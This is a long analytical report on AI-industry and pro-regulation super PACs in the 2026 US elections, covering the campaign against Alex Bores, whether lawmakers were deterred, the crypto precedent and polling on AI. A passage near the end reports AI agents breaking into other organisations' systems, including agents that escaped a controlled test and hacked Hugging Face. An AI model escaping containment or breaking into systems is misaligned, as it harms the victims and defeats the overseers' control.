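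The network did support candidates who shared its main aim, including Andy Barr, a Senate candidate in Kentucky who favoured a federal law blocking state AI rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). But people who sincerely thought state AI laws were dangerous would have had little reason to help Hoyle, unless they hoped to change her mind. Her goodwill as a sitting member of Congress was useful to companies with business in Washington, whatever her views. A New York Times analysis of both networks' spending, reported in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, similarly found that they had "ingratiated themselves with front-runners" likely to hold power in the next Congress.

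### Whether the network attacked anyone else

Citation Needed's record of FEC filings shows that Leading the Future's super PACs spent money to oppose only one candidate, Bores. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* lists $98,000 spent against Cain, a Texas Republican, but doesn't identify the group that spent it. The group was almost certainly Public First, not Leading the Future. Public First reported spending about $838,000 against Republicans, and subtracting the $740,000 it spent against Franzese leaves $98,000.

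The same log lists $8.6 million of spending against Democrats, about $400,000 more than Citation Needed attributes to the campaign against Bores. Duplicate entries or another group's advertisements could explain the difference. The filings would not include any attack that Build American AI ran as an issue advertisement. Spending to support a candidate can also hurt her opponents, as it did in Bean's primary, but it does not publicly punish any of them for their views on AI.

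### Bores, Wiener and Rutinel

Two other state legislators who sponsored AI laws ran for the House in 2026, and both won with help from Public First. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 53, which New York borrowed from when it amended the RAISE Act. Manny Rutinel, a Colorado state representative, sponsored his state's 2024 AI law, which aims to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending.

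| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener | Manny Rutinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject of the law | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Discrimination |
| State of the law in November 2025 | Awaiting the governor's decision | Signed | Signed |
| Known ties to AI safety donors | Many direct donors; $13 million to $15 million from Public First | An AI safety group co-sponsored an earlier bill; $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Help from Public First |
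| Leading the Future's spending against him | $8.2 million | None | None |
| Result | Lost the primary | Elected | Elected |

Wiener's ties to the AI safety movement were older than Bores's. In 2024 he wrote SB 1047, a stricter bill that the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, helped sponsor. The nonprofit had received grants from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener announced his candidacy for Congress in October 2025, a month before the network named its first target.

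Both the interest and the credibility explanations predict an attack on Wiener, but the network spent nothing against him. He had written more AI legislation than Bores, and an opponent who wanted to expose the movement's influence could have found plenty of material in SB 1047. The network also spent nothing against Rutinel, which is a problem mainly for the interest explanation, because he had written a law that imposed costs on companies using AI but appears to have had weaker ties to safety donors. The comparison of ties is approximate because there seems to be no count of Wiener's or Rutinel's individual donors comparable to the one for Bores.

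Two practical differences may explain the choice better. Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign the RAISE Act, so an attack on Bores could still affect it, while California and Colorado had already enacted their laws. Bores was also easier to beat because he was a little-known candidate in a crowded primary, whereas Wiener had represented San Francisco in the state Senate for years. Rutinel was running in a closely divided district held by a Republican, the kind of general-election race that the network mostly avoided.

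If these were the reasons, the network chose the opponent whose defeat would be most useful and most achievable. This choice fits both self-interested and sincere donors, as does the decision not to attack Lasher. Bores's links to effective altruists may have made him a more attractive target, but similar links were not enough to make the network attack Wiener. The pattern is weak evidence because many different rules for choosing targets would single out Bores if the network attacked only one person.

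Wiener's and Rutinel's victories are clearer evidence against one prediction of the credibility explanation, that the movement's support loses candidates votes. Miller and colleagues report that Rutinel made his work on AI laws central to his campaign. He won in a very good year for Democrats and might have won by more without Public First, but association with AI safety was not enough to defeat either man.

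### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, which had pledged money for Bores late in his primary, later attacked candidates itself. Two Democratic operatives founded the group in June 2026, with support from union members and AI safety researchers, to oppose Leading the Future. It supports AI safety rules and stronger workers' rights. In mid-July it reported nearly $400,000 in cash, according to Axios, about one-eightieth of what Leading the Future had.

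The new group spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and a similar amount against Flint in Montana, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. UA.News, summarising the same TechCrunch article, gives more than $1 million for the two races together. Flint lost, and Gomez lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, whom the group spent $300,000 supporting.

Gomez's defeat is the closest counterpart to Bores's in 2026, but the attack came from the side that favours regulation. As with Bores, it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed to the defeat. Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, attributed the national results partly to "the revolt against data centers". If that revolt was strong enough to defeat incumbents, some would have lost even without her group's advertising. Flint also lost in an election where Republicans were losing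 elsewhere. Still, incumbents deciding whether to accept the industry's help can now consider both Bores's defeat and Gomez's.

### Donors who withdrew

Leading the Future never received the second $25 million it had expected from Greg and Anna Brockman in early 2026. The New York Times reported on 30 September that Greg Brockman had told OpenAI's staff in June that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes his explanation in the message that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction.

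His public explanation was about the harm to OpenAI, whose employees had been complaining for weeks. He did not say that he had changed his mind about AI regulation, and in an interview in May he had said only that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which staff pressed Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement saying that no outside political group spoke for it, and Brockman sent his message ten days later. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

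NDTV Profit reports that the employees pushed back after the Bores race, but Brockman had told them of his decision almost two weeks before the primary, so the result cannot have caused it, though the attacks on Bores may have. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, credited progressives who had tried to make the group as "toxic" as AIPAC. Brockman's message supports Lovely's account better, since it mentions the effect on people at OpenAI but not on Democrats.

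Ron Conway, the only Democrat among the network's named donors, broke with it in mid-October. He said through a spokesperson that he would not give again, and he started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. His $500,000 had gone to Think Big, which spent nearly half its money against a Democrat. The donation was less than 1 per cent of the network's disclosed funds, so his departure mattered more for its claim to support both parties than for its budget.

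Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future was "in dire straits" after it reported no new donations between July and September. It had lost momentum with donors but was not short of money. The group told TechCrunch that it would continue spending in the 2028 elections. Guardrails Alliance said it would oppose the candidates the AI industry supports.

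## Whether other lawmakers were deterred

Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that when Leading the Future named Bores as its target, it promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who played political games with American leadership in AI. Bores and his allies concluded that the network cared less about his seat than about frightening other lawmakers. Some legislators said they were nervous, but there is much less evidence that they dropped their bills.

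### How one attack can affect many votes

Deterrence of this kind begins when a rich group picks one lawmaker, says publicly which bill provoked it, and spends heavily against him. Other lawmakers then think they are more likely to be targeted if they sponsor a similar bill. Each weighs that risk against what the bill is worth to them, and some who were undecided drop it. The group may therefore influence everyone who watched the campaign while paying for only one, and if the threat works, it can keep the rest of its money.

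An attack on a candidate can deter other lawmakers even if it doesn't cause his defeat. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* quotes one person familiar with AI political spending, who described the plan as "Defeat one of eight candidates and call it a victory". Other politicians see that the sponsor of an AI law lost, and they are no better able than researchers to tell whether he would have lost anyway.

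The threat is much stronger for some lawmakers than for others. Suppose that 200 legislators are thinking of sponsoring AI bills, and that the network runs four more campaigns like the one against Bores, roughly as many as the $34 million it held in October 2026 would buy. If it chose targets at random, each sponsor would face a 2 per cent chance of an attack. If an attack lowered a candidate's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, sponsoring a bill would lower it by 0.4 of a point on average, which few politicians would notice. But if the network considered only the ten who had written major bills and were running for Congress, each would face a 40 per cent chance of an attack and an average drop of eight points.

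These numbers are invented, but they show why a few attacks could discourage authors of bills without discouraging co-sponsors. Discouraging authors might be enough to stop legislation, since co-sponsors can only join a bill that someone else has written. An attack on a state legislative candidate would cost far less than $8 million, so the same money could threaten many more candidates at the state level.

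### The cryptocurrency precedent

Fairshake had used this method in 2024. Three cryptocurrency companies provided most of its money, and Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $135 million on that year's elections, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. A person familiar with Fairshake's approach told the New Yorker that it would help politicians who favoured cryptocurrency, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart".

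Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California, was running for the Senate when she learned that Fairshake planned to spend about $10 million against her in the last three weeks before the primary. Duhigg (2024), in *Silicon Valley’s Influence Game*, reports that she had taken few positions on cryptocurrency. A website aligned with Fairshake claimed that she had voted against the industry in a committee, but she was not on that committee. The advertisements, which did not mention cryptocurrency, called her a bully and falsely implied that she had recently taken money from drug and oil companies.

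Porter came third with 15 per cent of the vote. People familiar with Fairshake told Duhigg that its backers did not care much about her and wanted to warn other candidates. He found that candidates in New York, Arizona, Maryland and Michigan then began to publicly support cryptocurrency and vote for the industry's bills.

Fairshake's most expensive target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised the crypto industry. Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* reports that a Fairshake affiliate spent $40.13 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. The Block's *Former Sen. Sherrod Brown defeats Jon Husted* (2026) reports $12 million, probably a partial count, since Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026) also gives more than $40 million.

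After Brown lost, Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman and later also co-leader of Leading the Future, said that voters had "sent a clear message" about Brown's agenda, according to The Land, a Cleveland news site. Tim Scott, the Republican who now chairs the Banking Committee, thanked people at a cryptocurrency conference "for getting rid of Sherrod Brown", as White recorded. But Scott was flattering potential donors, and Brown might have lost without Fairshake. In The New Republic's *Why Sherrod Brown Might Beat the Crypto Industry This Time*, the political scientist David Cohen points out that Brown shared the ballot with Kamala Harris, who did badly in Ohio.

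The next Congress was much friendlier to the industry. It passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The Texas Tribune (2026) counts the act among the major cryptocurrency laws passed since Fairshake's campaigns. Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry’s Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) quotes a report crediting Fairshake and its donors with helping to "assemble a broadly pro-crypto coalition in Congress". Some members of that coalition owed their seats to the spending, so fear of it need not explain their support. Republicans had also won both chambers and the presidency, and most of them already supported the industry.

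Brown's own conduct is better evidence of fear, or at least caution. When he ran for the Senate again in 2026, Ackley of Bloomberg Government quoted his campaign as saying he would "keep an open mind towards all issues". Axios also found that he had softened his stance on cryptocurrency. He had seen the possible consequences of criticizing the industry, but he may have judged that the subject would not win him votes in Ohio.

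Not every lawmaker was deterred, however. In September 2026 the Senate failed to advance the Clarity Act, a digital assets bill that the industry badly wanted. Two of the Democrats who voted against it, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, had received Fairshake's support, according to The Block's *Clarity Act fallout* (2026). Senate Democrats objected that the bill would let Trump profit personally from cryptocurrency. Less than a week later, Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown. "The ads are in Ohio, but the message is for Washington," the political scientist Henrik Schatzinger told The New Republic. Brown won despite the spending. Adam Billen of Encode AI had evidently overstated the industry's influence when he said earlier in the year that it had scared Democrats into submission "until the end of time".

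### What is different about AI

Fairshake's threat worked best on politicians who had nothing to lose by giving in. Most voters ignore cryptocurrency, as Piper noted, so a candidate could stop criticizing it without disappointing anyone. But a politician who drops an AI bill may have to explain that decision to voters worried about their jobs and electricity costs. Bores drew the same contrast when he said, in an interview quoted in *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, that "Everybody is thinking about AI." Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

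Unlike in the cryptocurrency fight, supporters of regulation also had money. Brad Carson said he founded Public First because the cryptocurrency fight had lacked a "countervailing voice", and because politicians would "be scared of a Death Star of $100 million" even if the public agreed with them. Its spending for Bores gave other sponsors of AI bills some reason to expect help. More groups joined later, including Tomorrow Together, which bought $2.5 million of advertising against Republican senators in Ohio and Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

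This protection was uneven. Jobs and Democracy spent about four-fifths of its money on Bores, and a little-known state legislator could hardly expect $13 million in support. But the pro-regulation groups could also make siding with the industry politically riskier. In the Illinois primaries in March 2026, some candidates for state office publicly distanced themselves from technology companies' donations, according to Transformer's *AI's next big blue battleground*. A group funded by Meta spent more than $560,000 supporting four legislative candidates there, only one of whom won. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project said such results would make candidates "think twice about accepting this support".

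### What legislators said

Monique Priestley, a Democrat in Vermont's House of Representatives, was running for the state Senate while the network was attacking Bores. She and Bores belonged to a group of about 20 state legislators who work on technology and regularly compare notes. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* quotes her as saying "It's terrifying" and "We're all pretty nervous." She also said that the attention had made members want to help each other.

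Priestley described a more ordinary kind of pressure in AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026). Of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists, 166 (about a third) had weighed in on her data privacy bill, which the governor vetoed. Priestley, who like many state legislators had another full-time job, compared it to "running around against an army of full-time lobbyists". Such lobbying can wear down a sponsor without threatening her seat, so a bill's failure does not by itself show that a super PAC frightened anyone.

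Bores told AP that if he lost, the attempt to intimidate Congress "will be successful". He was asking for votes at the time and had good reason to present his race as decisive. Priestley had less to gain from saying that she was scared, so her testimony is more persuasive, but she described how she and her colleagues felt and did not say that any of them had abandoned a bill.

Other politicians seemed undeterred. Days after Bores lost, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Michigan, proposed public ownership and governance of AI, which went far beyond the RAISE Act. He shrugged when a reporter asked whether he feared the industry's super PACs, according to The New Republic. Candidates on the left may even welcome attacks from these groups. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) had called the one on Bores "a badge of honor".

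On 16 June 2026, a week before the primary in Manhattan, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter shows that opposition to the industry's main aim was still widespread. However, it is weak evidence that lawmakers were undeterred, because signing with 202 others is much safer than being a bill's only author.

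### The weakening of the RAISE Act

The most important concession in New York, removing the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, came after the super PAC network's launch. Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores while Governor Hochul was deciding what to do about the bill. Andreessen Horowitz was also backing the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that planned to spend more than $100,000 opposing AI regulation in New York, according to Transformer.

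These pressures may have influenced Hochul, who faced re-election in 2026. But she also had reasons unrelated to the super PAC. California had just enacted a milder law she could copy, and Trump was threatening states that went further. Legislators had already removed the audits and employee protections before the network existed, so the industry could apparently win concessions without it. Bores and his colleagues accepted her changes because she could veto the bill. The episode is therefore better evidence that the industry influenced one governor than that legislators were deterred.

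### State bills in 2026

Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. This suggests that the attack on Bores did not frighten legislators generally. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one trade group counted 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

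The number of bills is a poor measure of their strength. Many in Illinois were "messaging bills", which legislators introduce to show voters where they stand and do not expect to pass. AP also found that legislators were proposing narrower measures than before, often about chatbots and children, after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones. Legislators may have done this partly because they feared an attack, but they may also have wanted to write bills a governor would sign.

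Illinois is the clearest counterexample to deterrence, because it was one of the four states where Leading the Future had promised to begin. Its legislature passed SB 315 almost unanimously. The bill requires developers of large models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, as California and New York do. It also requires an independent audit of whether developers follow their own policies, which Bores had been unable to keep in the RAISE Act. The sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told AP that "we're pretty independent", dismissing Trump's threats against state laws.

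Where bills failed or lost their strongest provisions, reporters usually attributed this to someone other than the network:

| State | Measure | What happened in 2026 | Pressure that reporters identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315, on catastrophic risk | Passed almost unanimously | Trump's threats against state AI laws |
| Connecticut | SB 5, a broad AI law | Signed | A technology trade group asked for a veto |
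| Colorado | 2024 law against AI discrimination | Replaced with a weaker law about notifying people | The governor, and lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department |
| Utah | HB 286, on catastrophic risk and child safety | Died in the Senate | A letter from the White House |
| Florida | Governor DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights" | The House refused to advance it | The Speaker's deference to Trump |
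| Louisiana and Missouri | Several AI bills | Stalled | The Trump administration |

California's legislators also kept working on new rules. In June they were advancing bills to stop employers from relying solely on AI to dismiss workers and to restrict advertising based on children's conversations with chatbots.

Utah shows how effective a threat from the White House could be among Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, wrote a bill much like New York's law, with added protection for children and for employees who reported problems. A House committee passed it unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which soon died. Fiefia then challenged a sitting senator, Dan McCay, who had said the bill would drive AI companies out of Utah. On the day Bores lost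 in Manhattan, Fiefia beat McCay by 69.5 per cent to 30.5. He intends to introduce the bill again, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

None of this rules out deterrence, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. If a legislator saw the attack on Bores and chose another subject, her decision would not show up in counts of failed bills, and reporters would not know to ask her about it.

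Researchers could look for indirect signs of deterrence by interviewing legislators anonymously or asking legislative drafting offices how many AI bills members had requested and then abandoned. They could also compare legislators who planned to run for Congress with similar colleagues who did not, before and after November 2025. If the network deterred legislators, those planning to run should have become less willing to sponsor AI bills. No such study appears to exist, so the number of bills deterred could be anywhere from none to dozens.

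### Whether the network lost its power to frighten

Bores lost, but many people on both sides thought the attack on him had made the network less frightening. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Politico that Leading the Future had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians "don't seem particularly afraid of". Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that one could reasonably argue the network should have supported Bores, since Lasher wanted to stop data centre construction.

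Calvin and Carson had an obvious interest in telling other politicians not to worry. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." The network had shown that it would spend $8 million against a state legislator, and he did not win a seat in Congress. In July, an article reposted as *Big Money Moves to Block AI Regulations* still described the network's leaders as running the "Death Star".

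The network's later conduct supports Calvin more than Kovacevich. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack anyone else in the same way, and by the end of the election its super PACs had reported no spending against any other candidate. Two days after the New York primary, it announced $600,000 to support Jay Feely, a Republican candidate in Arizona. It had returned to supporting allies, which may win goodwill but gives opponents little to fear. Fairshake, by contrast, attacked Brown a second time, with more than $120 million available. Legislators who wrote AI bills after June could see that the network had made an example of only one candidate.

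Money can also influence lawmakers without frightening them. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, said in the public radio report *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that this kind of spending "helps shape who is at the table" when legislators write new laws. A member of Congress whom the network helped elect may take its calls for years, and counting attacks would not measure that influence.

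### Congress and preemption

Congress passed neither a national AI standard nor a ban on state AI rules during the campaign. It had been deadlocked on the subject since before Leading the Future existed, so its inaction is poor evidence that the network deterred anyone. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reports that the passage of even a relatively weak bill on electricity costs was uncertain when the Senate entered its last week before the election.

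The Trump administration tried to limit state laws by other means. After its executive order of December 2025, it published a framework in March 2026 asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that said federal rules already override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these was a statute.

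In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked on a compromise. Their June draft proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and members of both parties criticised it. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. New York's law covers risk transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's bill also covers audits.

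By June, OpenAI also supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, according to Politico, and Reuters reported in September that it was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Carson claimed that pressure from his network had made OpenAI distance itself from Leading the Future. Lawmakers had less reason to fear punishment for proposing federal rules once OpenAI, whose president had funded the attacks, was calling for such rules itself. A national law could still benefit OpenAI if it replaced stricter state laws.

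After Democrats won both chambers in November, Trahan moved the bill away from what the network wanted. Her new outline provides for "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people better than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte. More than two dozen House members from both parties also publicly associated themselves with AI safety five months after Bores lost, by forming a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

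A defender of the network's strategy could reply that the network never needed to frighten most of Congress. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so 41 senators can block them. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, so they will need at least four Republican votes. If Trump vetoed a strict bill, 34 senators could sustain the veto. The network could therefore stop a strict federal law with help from senators who already agree with it, and would have to discourage only the few Republicans who might vote with Democrats.

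The network's stated goal, a federal law overriding state AI laws, also needs 60 votes in the Senate, and the industry cannot get those by frightening a minority. The Clarity Act failed because Fairshake could not keep the support of the Democrats it had helped elect. If each side in the Senate can block the other, states remain free to write their own rules, and Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November. To prevent new AI laws in those states, the industry would have to persuade or frighten many more legislators, most of whom Leading the Future has never attacked.

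## What voters thought about AI and its regulation

Most Americans supported AI regulation in both 2025 and 2026, and they became more pessimistic about the technology. Polls show no sign that support for regulation fell while the industry was attacking AI safety advocates. But if the credibility explanation is right, some people who once believed the advocates' warnings should have stopped worrying about AI or wanting rules for it.

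Support for AI regulation is a poor measure of trust in the people who campaign for it. A voter may want rules for AI because a data centre could raise her electricity bill, without having heard of effective altruism or thought about biological weapons.

### Support for rules and expectations of harm

In the week before Leading the Future's launch, 68 per cent of adults wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61 per cent to ensure economic stability, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Thirteen months later, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Most also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards. The 68 and 73 per cent figures are not directly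 comparable, because the first concerns the government's role and the second the companies' conduct, but support for regulation is unlikely to have fallen much between the two polls.

Pollsters who repeated a question found that views of AI had worsened. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points in a year. The share expecting more harm than good in education rose 10 points, to 64 per cent. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) describes an NBC News survey from early 2026 in which 57 per cent of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November election expected AI to harm society more than help it.

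| Date | Poll | Sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13–18 August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos | 4,446 adults | Should the government regulate AI to ensure public safety? | 68% yes |
| 27 February–3 March 2026 | NBC News | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% the opposite |
| Published 30 March 2026 | Quinnipiac | Adults | Will AI do more good or more harm in your day-to-day life? | 55% more harm (44% in April 2025) |
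| Four days to 20 September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, online | Have AI companies gone far enough to prevent serious harm? | 73% worried they had not |
| November 2026 | NBC News exit poll | Voters, at polling places, by phone and online | Will AI do society more harm or more good? | About 67% more harm |

The questions in the table are paraphrased because news reports of the NBC and September polls do not give the full wording. The exit poll was by far the largest. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reported that interviewers would visit more than 450 polling places in 15 battleground states and that the national sample would probably exceed 75,000.

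Leading the Future argued that regulation would help China, but in the September poll 73 per cent said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23 per cent said the reverse. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had failed to resonate where the party most needed it to.

The argument for deregulation drew more support when it did not mention reducing safety. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed people an unattributed quotation from David Sacks that called for cutting red tape so that American companies could win. More people agreed (35 per cent) than disagreed (21 per cent). A quotation from Marc Andreessen that called developing AI a moral obligation drew less support, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing.

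### How much AI mattered to their votes

Estimates of how many voters treated AI as a priority range from 3 per cent to 56 per cent, mostly because pollsters asked in different ways.

Navigator Research's *Navigator Update* (2025) asked registered voters to choose the five issues most important "for the President and Congress to focus on". In December 2025, 7 per cent chose AI, and the share reportedly reached 21 per cent in a later wave. Voters could choose five of about 20 issues, so the average issue scored about 22 per cent, and the increase moved AI from near the bottom of the list to the middle.

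Far fewer people chose AI when they could name only two issues. The share was 3 per cent in Puck's *April 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) and 4 per cent in Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), which used the same question. In June, 46 per cent chose the cost of living and 29 per cent political corruption.

The NBC exit poll gave the highest figure because it asked voters about one subject at a time, which let them call any number of subjects major. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. In the CBS News exit poll, about nine in ten voters called government corruption a major factor (CBS News, 2026). The 56 per cent figure also concerns data centres, so it does not measure the share who voted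 on AI safety.

| Question format | Date | Share choosing AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Two most important of 16 issues | April and June 2026 | 3%, then 4% |
| Five most important of about 20 issues | December 2025, then a later wave | 7%, then reportedly 21% |
| Data centres rated alone, "crucial" or "major" | November 2026 | 56% |

### Data centres and jobs

Most opponents of data centres had local reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports a survey that asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 to explain their views in their own words. The most common concern was the environment, mentioned in 28 per cent of answers, followed by quality of life (15 per cent) and utility bills (10 per cent). Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*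 (2026) likewise attributes the change in opinion to electricity rates, water use and doubts about how many jobs the centres create.

Measured opposition to new data centres depends partly on the answers that pollsters offered. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 49 per cent of respondents opposed new data centres in their area, 21 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent chose the middle answer, "neither". The August survey found 65 per cent opposed and the exit poll 76 per cent. Some of that difference may reflect a real change in opinion over the year.

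CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help were more open to one. The polls do not show whether dislike of AI led people to oppose data centres or living near a noisy one led them to dislike AI.

Fear of job losses was also common well before the later scandals. In June 2026, 53 per cent of adults worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Concern about privacy was even more common. In April, 63 per cent of the 1,001 registered voters surveyed in Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* said AI hurt people's privacy. The RAISE Act does not address electricity bills, lay-offs or personal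 data, so these worries are only indirect evidence of support for it.

### Catastrophic risk

Many people think an AI catastrophe is possible, but few rank it among their main concerns. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that 61 per cent of respondents in May 2023 said AI could threaten civilisation. This was six months after FTX collapsed, so the disgrace of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had evidently not made that idea unacceptable to most of the public.

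Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a stricter question that The Argument magazine put to 3,008 registered voters just before the New York primary. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6 per cent listed AI among their two top issues. Because 25 per cent expected extinction but did not rank AI that high, only about 2 per cent did both. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, close to the 6 per cent among all voters. The rounded figures allow only an approximate comparison, but people who said they expected extinction seem to have voted on much the same issues as everyone else.

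Support for fining AI companies after a disaster was strong. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, in a national sample and six states. Nationally, 69 per cent supported major fines if an AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, 70 per cent if one gave instructions to a terrorist, and 70 per cent if a chatbot persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against preemption but says it tried to word the questions neutrally. Fining a company after a disaster is also a different policy from requiring it to publish a safety plan beforehand.

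Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closer to testing the RAISE Act's approach. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to a script to show how they feel about it. The firm held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. Participants supported government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and four other measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked the specific measures more than the general idea of "more regulation".

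If that finding applies more widely, advocates could lose an argument about extinction without losing public support for their bills. It would also limit the effect of the network's "doomer" label, which attacked a belief that many supporters of AI rules did not hold. But focus groups are too small to give reliable percentages, and Engagious was looking for messages that would help the case for regulation.

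### The break-ins disclosed from July 2026

From July 2026, companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bores lost in June, before these disclosures, so people polled from August onwards had more reason to worry about AI than those who voted in his race.

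Engagious's first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. The second script replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack, and participants who had dismissed catastrophic risk as conjecture now found it plausible. The firm had also made other changes to the script, including acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction, so it could not isolate the effect of the story.

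Most participants had not heard of the attack before their August session, so it can explain only part of the public's pessimism at that point. Quinnipiac had also measured its 11-point rise months before anyone disclosed a break-in. The attack may have had more effect by September, when 39 per cent of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society, up from 36 per cent in August. But that change is small enough to be sampling error, and the poll also came after a much-publicised resignation at Anthropic and calls from major AI companies for a slowdown. 69 per cent of respondents had followed the news of those calls.

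### What people knew about effective altruism

Very few Americans knew what effective altruism was, so very few could have turned against it. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises charities and their funders, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12 per cent of adults would claim to have heard of the movement, but 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Only 1 to 2 per cent showed some knowledge of effective altruism when asked to explain it in their own words. The previous wave of the survey, *Pulse 2024*, had found similarly low awareness.

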